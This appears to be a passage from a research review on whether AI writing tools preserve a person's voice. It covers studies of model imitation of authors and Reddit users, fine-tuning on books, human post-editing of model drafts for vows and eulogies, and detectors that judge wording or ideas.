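These findings are relevant to the personal-style settings in writing products, which save a user's preferences and apply them to later requests. Wang and colleagues mention that Claude offered settings for tone, voice and formality in May 2025. They argue that a few such controls can't capture an individual style, which is why they studied writing samples, but they didn't test the settings. Two people who both choose "informal" and "warm" give the model the same information about their style. Patel's results suggest that a setting that stores only a description will work less well than one that also gives the model the user's own texts with each request.

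### Writers the model already knows

A model may not need writing samples if it learned enough about the writer in training. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) mainly studied whether recent models can identify the author of an anonymous text. They also asked Claude Opus 5.5 to write two comments in the style of each of 565 Reddit users, giving it only the username and the name of a forum. They then showed the model each comment and asked who had written it.

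| What Opus 5.5 knew about the user | Users | Named from at least one imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Called the user familiar and had identified their real comments | 166 | 45% |
| Called the user familiar but had not identified their real comments | 219 | 4% |
| Had identified their real comments but didn't call the user familiar | 31 | 16% |
| Neither | 149 | 0% |

A current model can therefore write recognisable imitations of some people who have never published a book. But the same model wrote and judged the imitations, and it could have identified a writer by a favourite subject or opinion as much as by style. Desai and colleagues say they didn't test whether human readers would recognise anyone.

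The ability also varies widely between writers. It depends on how much of a person's writing was probably in the training data, so it favours prolific public writers. Someone whose letters and diaries have never been online is in the same position as the 149 users whom the model couldn't imitate at all. The model can pick up such a person's voice only from what they give it.

### Training on one author's books

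Fine-tuning a model on one person's texts can change writing habits that remain when the samples are only included in a prompt. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) provides the best evidence of this.

In one study, 28 writers from leading American master's programmes in creative writing were paid to imitate 50 celebrated authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood, in excerpts of up to 450 words. For each excerpt, the writer received 20 passages by the author, a description of the author's style, and details of what the new passage should contain. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same material as a prompt.

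For 30 of the living authors, the researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o:

1. They bought the author's complete works and cut them into excerpts of 250 to 650 words.
2. GPT-4o described what happens in each excerpt.
3. They trained a separate copy of GPT-4o to produce the real excerpt from its description.
4. They gave this copy the details of a passage that they had left out of the training, and it wrote its own version.

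The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared pairs of excerpts, one human and one AI, without knowing which was which. The writers never judged their own work. For some pairs they chose the better-written excerpt. For others they also saw the author's original passage and chose the excerpt that better captured its style and voice. The table shows how often they chose the AI excerpt.

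| Question and readers | Prompted AI | Fine-tuned AI |
|---|---|---|
| Closer to the author's voice: trained writers | 29% | 74% |
| Closer to the author's voice: general readers | 51% | 80% |
| Better written: trained writers | 27% | 58% |
| Better written: general readers | 57% | 70% |

The paper emphasises odds ratios, which run as high as 16.65 and make the preferences look more extreme than percentages do. Each ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI by the odds of choosing the human. If readers choose the AI 80% of the time, those odds are 4 to 1 and 1 to 4, so the ratio is 16. The table's percentages for prompted AI come from reversing this calculation.

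Fine-tuning greatly changed the judgments of the trained writers, who had clearly preferred the human imitations to those from prompted models, even though the models had seen 20 samples. Readers as a whole found the fine-tuned AI closer to the author's voice for 29 of 30 authors. Fine-tuning also removed most of the traces that detectors look for. Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts as AI-written but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones.

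Readers' judgments of quality and voice didn't always match. General readers thought the prompted excerpts were better written than the human ones but no closer to the author's voice. Trained writers preferred the fine-tuned model by a much wider margin on voice than on quality. A reader's praise for an edited memoir therefore doesn't show that it still sounds like the person who wrote it.

Even the judgements about voice are limited, because readers compared the AI's imitation with one that the researchers paid another writer $75 to produce, and never with a new passage by the author being imitated. The study shows that a fine-tuned model can mimic an author better than a talented human can, but not that someone who knows the author's books well would accept the result as that author's work.

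A writer's voice also includes what the writer notices and wants to say, but the researchers supplied the content of every passage, so the model never had to choose either. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports a similar experiment in which expert readers also came to prefer the AI's writing after the model was fine-tuned. In interviews afterwards, many of the writers said the value of writing lies in its process and intention, not in the quality of the result.

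Fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words with it cost a median of $81 per author, while the trained writers would have earned $25,000 for a manuscript of that length. The $81 doesn't include editing the raw text into a book. For most people, the bigger obstacle is having enough writing to train on. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that imitations of authors with more published work were no better, but all 30 authors had published books, so the results don't show that a diary or a few dozen emails would be enough. The study also used GPT-4o, which newer models have since replaced.

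## Whether editing a model's draft restores a voice

Few people have enough writing to fine-tune a model, and asking a model to preserve a voice only partly works. Writers can also rework the model's draft by hand, which researchers call post-editing. Translators have long revised machine output this way to save time. Someone editing wedding vows drafted by a model has the harder job of replacing the model's voice with their own.

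### An experiment with vows, apologies and eulogies

Baumler and colleagues tested whether people can restore their own voice by editing a model's draft. They registered their hypotheses and main analyses in advance, which makes it harder to select favourable results later. They recruited 100 people online and analysed data from the 81 who finished the study and edited at least one draft.

Each participant chose six of eight kinds of personal writing, such as apologies, wedding vows, condolence letters and eulogies. For each task, they first listed details to include, which the researchers asked them to invent for privacy. They then wrote two texts alone. For the other four, OpenAI's o4-mini turned the details into a short draft, which participants spent at least two minutes editing to sound like themselves.

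Because the writers supplied the main facts, they could concentrate on style. The researchers also checked whether the writers' lists had influenced the style of o4-mini's drafts. Drafts for one person were no more alike in style than drafts for different people, so everyone started from the same default voice.

The researchers measured style with LUAR, the embedding that had best matched unaided texts to their authors. They used each person's two unaided texts as the reference for that person's style. They then repeated the tests with the embedding that Wegmann and colleagues built to control for topic. The table gives the differences as Hedges' g.

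| Comparison | LUAR | Wegmann's embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Draft's similarity to the writer's unaided texts, after editing against before | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Draft's similarity to model text, after editing against before | −0.41 | −0.55 |
| Edited draft's similarity to the writer's unaided texts, against its similarity to model text | −1.43 | −2.30 |
| Similarity between different people's texts, edited against unaided | 1.42 | 1.03 |
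| Edited draft's similarity to other people's edited drafts, against its similarity to the writer's unaided texts | 1.14 | 2.09 |

Editing moved the drafts away from the model's style and toward the writer's own. Edited drafts were closer to their own writers' unaided texts than to other people's, so the writers had done more than make the drafts sound human in general.

But the edited drafts were still much closer to the model's writing than to the writer's own. On tasks where participants gave style the highest importance, the unedited drafts scored about 0.51 for similarity to the writer and 0.73 for similarity to the model. Editing changed these scores to about 0.56 and 0.69, closing roughly two fifths of the gap.

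The remaining gap may look larger than it is, because model texts closely resemble one another and each person's reference is only two short texts. Measuring how closely one person's unaided texts resemble each other would help, since an edited draft probably wouldn't resemble them more closely than that.

The evidence that people's texts became more alike doesn't depend on those individual references. Drafts edited by different people were more varied than the model's drafts, but much less varied than texts people wrote alone. Length may have exaggerated the similarity somewhat, because the model's drafts were about one and a half times as long as the unaided texts, and longer texts score as more alike with some embeddings.

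### What people changed and what they left

Participants edited the drafts to have five times as many contractions as the originals. Some switched to British spelling or added religious language to eulogies. Others replaced "assistance" with "help", or cut "an amazing spirit, one whose generosity knew no bounds" to "an amazing man".

They left most of the model's less well-known habits in place. "Exploring", "guiding" and "understanding" each appeared about 15 to 30 times in the drafts they edited and at most once in their unaided texts, yet they removed each word only twice. They even kept 77% of the em dashes, which many people now associate with AI.

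Some of the edits that brought a draft closer to the participant's own writing were mistakes. One participant added a line about "anotjer year of adventures" and left out the space after two commas. The additions raised the draft's similarity to the participant's own writing from 0.57 to 0.80. When the researchers corrected the slips, the score fell to 0.70, so the slips accounted for more than two fifths of the gain. This person had also left out the space after all six commas in their unaided texts, a habit that a grammar checker would have erased.

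A few long edits worked about as well as many small ones, but changing more of the text generally helped. One person editing an apology changed roughly a third of the words, admitting to "causing a bit of a scene in the restaurant to put it mildly!", and the draft moved much closer to that person's style. Another person, editing wedding vows, changed only about a tenth of the words, such as replacing "quick wit" with "love", and the similarity score fell slightly.

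### Why edited drafts feel like the writer's own

Participants thought the edited drafts captured their style as well as the texts they had written alone (g = 0.01). When asked how they would write such texts in future, 58 of the 81 preferred to edit a model's draft, 20 preferred to write alone and three would use the draft unedited. Those who preferred to write alone gave more weight to the drafts' lack of originality, but no more to style.

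The heavy users in the study of essays about money felt they had lost their voice. Baumler's participants supplied the details and edited specifically for style, which may explain why they felt differently.

The measurements and the ratings may differ because the embeddings count traces that few writers would consider part of who they are, such as a missing space after a comma. The two embeddings also disagreed when Baumler and colleagues compared small groups by race and ethnicity. One placed the model's drafts closer to white participants' own style, and the other placed them closer to that of Hispanic and non-white participants.

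The other explanation is that people stop noticing the model's habits once they start from its text. They may look for a few well-known signs and accept the rest as close enough. *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of people writing with AI suggestions, supports this. Its participants found that suggestions shifted their attention from forming ideas to judging ready-made text, which they accepted first and personalised afterwards.

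The ratings may also be generous. Baumler and colleagues told participants that a $3 bonus depended on keeping a consistent style, although everyone received it. This gave participants a reason to edit carefully, but also to report that the result sounded like them. The letters were also never going to be sent, and people might read a real apology more closely.

Both explanations are probably partly right, and the evidence can't settle how much each contributes.

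Other readers might notice what the writer misses. Hwang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *It was 80% me, 20% AI*, had 19 professional writers write short passages with GPT-4, then showed work by six of them to 30 keen readers. The readers couldn't pick out the AI's contributions, but they rated passages written without AI as more likely to be a person's unaided work, by about 0.7 points on a five-point scale. They also thought the assisted passages preserved the writer's voice fairly well. The readers didn't know the writers, so the result doesn't show what a husband or wife would notice in edited vows.

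Writers may also call a text their own for reasons other than style. Most of Hwang's writers considered an assisted text authentic if they had contributed more than the AI, and they counted deciding what went in as a contribution. One called this "content gatekeeping". By that standard, a person who chose every sentence in an apology can rightly feel responsible for it, even if the model wrote most of them. Style still matters, since *Who Owns the Text?* found that AI help weakened people's sense of ownership and that matching the writer's style partly restored it.

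### Better prose and one's own voice

Professional editing can make a model's prose much better without making it sound like the person who asked for it. In *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024) paid 18 writers trained in creative writing to edit 1,057 paragraphs of fiction and creative non-fiction generated by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B.

The writers made 8,035 edits and gave a reason for each. Awkward wording accounted for 28%, poor sentence structure for 20%, unnecessary explanation for 18% and clichés for 17%. The rest dealt with overwrought prose, missing detail and inconsistent tense. The proportions were similar for all three models.

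Twelve of the writers then ranked different versions of 200 paragraphs without knowing how each had been produced. They ranked the professionally edited version first 65% of the time and the unedited one last 60% of the time. Versions edited by the models usually ranked in between.

These paragraphs had no author whose voice the editors could damage. Chakrabarty and colleagues point out that someone editing a person's writing has to make it clearer while keeping that person's style. The two aims can conflict. One of Baumler's participants added "She will forever be a part of our lives" to a draft, and a professional would probably have marked the line as a cliché. If the participant talks that way about someone who has died, cutting the line would improve the text but make it sound less like the participant.

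The professionals also kept much of the content the model had chosen. About 74% of their edits replaced words, 18% mainly deleted them and only 8% mainly added new material. In a memoir, the details missing from the draft may matter most, because a model can't know, for example, that the writer's grandmother counted the biscuits aloud.

A skilled editor can still give the text a personal style. Three of the writers edited the same 50 paragraphs, one of which described numbers "glaring back at me like an unsolvable riddle". One writer shortened this to "The numbers stared back", another deleted it, and the third had the numbers "barreling over one another as they raced to some unseemly height". These are three distinct voices, but each is the editor's, so a person who hires an editor to fix a model's draft may only be replacing the model's voice with the editor's.

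Automatic editing can also apply one standard to everyone. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) describes a system that finds weak phrases in a draft, rewrites them and scores the results for writing quality. If many people used such a system, their drafts could improve but converge on the same idea of good writing.

Software could instead mark weak phrases and leave the rewriting to the person. This may suit models' strengths, since Chakrabarty's automatic edits ranked no higher when a professional had chosen which phrases to fix, so the difficulty was in finding better words. Baumler and colleagues also suggest pointing out traces of a model's style, but they warn that telling writers what they sound like could intrude on their autonomy.

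### The stages at which writers accept help

Writers themselves don't treat all stages of the work alike. Reza, Thomas-Mitchell and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Writing with AI, on Human Terms*, interviewed 15 writers about planning, putting ideas into sentences, and reviewing. The writers guarded whichever stage they saw as their main contribution:

| | Planning | Sentences and revision |
|---|---|---|
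| Academic and other non-fiction writers | Want the ideas to be their own | Often accept help |
| Fiction writers | Often accept help | Want the wording to be their own |

A novelist felt most ownership over "sentences themselves" and saw many ideas as already shared by the culture. The novelist breaks grammatical rules on purpose and didn't want a model to correct that. A hobbyist fantasy writer used AI for starting prompts and settings but wanted to write the characters' dialogue and thoughts unaided.

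Most of the professional writers in Hwang's study similarly thought AI did the least harm in the "fuzzy area" between a first notion and a developed idea, when they were still working out what to say. Nearly all the writers usually had some vision for a piece before they started, and they worried that a writer without one would be more easily led by AI's suggestions.

Students' use of AI fits the pattern for academic work. In *Co-Writing with AI* (2026), 75% of students reported using it to check grammar and spelling, the most common use at the reviewing stage.

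What people hand over to AI also depends on how important the text is and how rushed they are. Reza's writers were happy to let AI handle routine emails, though one found it ironic to complete "Yours sincerely" with the tab key.

Most of Baumler's participants wanted to let a model write the first draft again, although by this account people should be least willing to do that for something like wedding vows. Baumler's participants had just tried both methods and found writing alone somewhat more tiring, whereas Reza's writers were describing their principles in an interview. Many of Reza's writers also cared about writing as a craft, and people who write only one eulogy in their lives may not share that interest.

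### Planning with a model and writing alone

The fiction writers' preference suggests a different approach, where the model helps plan and the person writes every sentence. This protects the person's wording well but their ideas much less.

*IdeaLens* (Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues, 2026) recounts that in August 2026 the Pangram detector classed a *Wall Street Journal* article by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller as entirely AI-generated. He replied, "Of course I used AI." The newspaper's opinion editor argued that what mattered was whether the article reflected the author's original argument. Pangram can't detect that because it classifies text by its wording.

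IdeaLens is a detector that assesses a text's ideas, using only an outline of its claims or events that another model has extracted. To test it, Rajendhran and colleagues had 17 computer-science students and academics write 50 stories in person. The writers worked from outlines of stories by GPT-5.6 Sol and never saw the stories. The researchers also had models write web articles from outlines of people's work.

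| Source of the ideas | Source of the wording | Flagged by IdeaLens | Flagged by Pangram |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI (stories) | 96% | 100% |
| AI | People (stories) | 68% | 8% |
| People | AI (web articles) | 7% | 92% |

The people's stories nearly always read as human in their wording, but two thirds still read as AI in their ideas. The writers had a complete outline to follow, which is an extreme form of planning with a model. Someone who asks for a few suggestions and ignores most of them would probably keep more of their own ideas. The test also can't show whether each story sounded like the person who wrote it.

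Still, lighter help can have a similar effect. In Doshi and Hauser's study, a few short AI ideas made writers' stories more alike. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, light users' essays resembled unaided ones, but those users had chosen how much to use the model.

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, compared the stages of writing directly by passing stories along a chain. One contributor planned a story, the next wrote it, and others then reviewed and revised it twice. On a scale where higher means more varied, stories produced entirely by people scored 0.53 and those entirely by GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.19. Readers rated the AI stories as more creative, at 5.10 out of 7 against 4.35.

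The researchers then had people take over one role in the AI chain. Variety rose much more when people planned or revised the stories than when they wrote the draft from an AI plan. The stories' creativity ratings stayed at the AI level when people did the planning but fell when people did the revising.

This experiment doesn't show that writing the draft yourself achieves little, because the AI revised people's drafts twice and may have removed much of what they had added. People's plans survived the same treatment better, probably because the AI tended to paraphrase and elaborate on what it received, whereas people more often dropped or transformed parts of the plot. The researchers also measured variety in meaning, not style.

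Baumler's participants chose the details and let the model supply the wording, while Rajendhran's writers did the reverse. Each group lost part of what makes a voice. A memoirist who wants to keep both could plan and write alone, then ask a model for comments. Some of Hwang's writers said they would prefer feedback to generated text. Even then, a comment can influence what a writer writes about. One participant in *Reactive Writers* disagreed with a suggestion so strongly that they wrote about its subject to argue against it.
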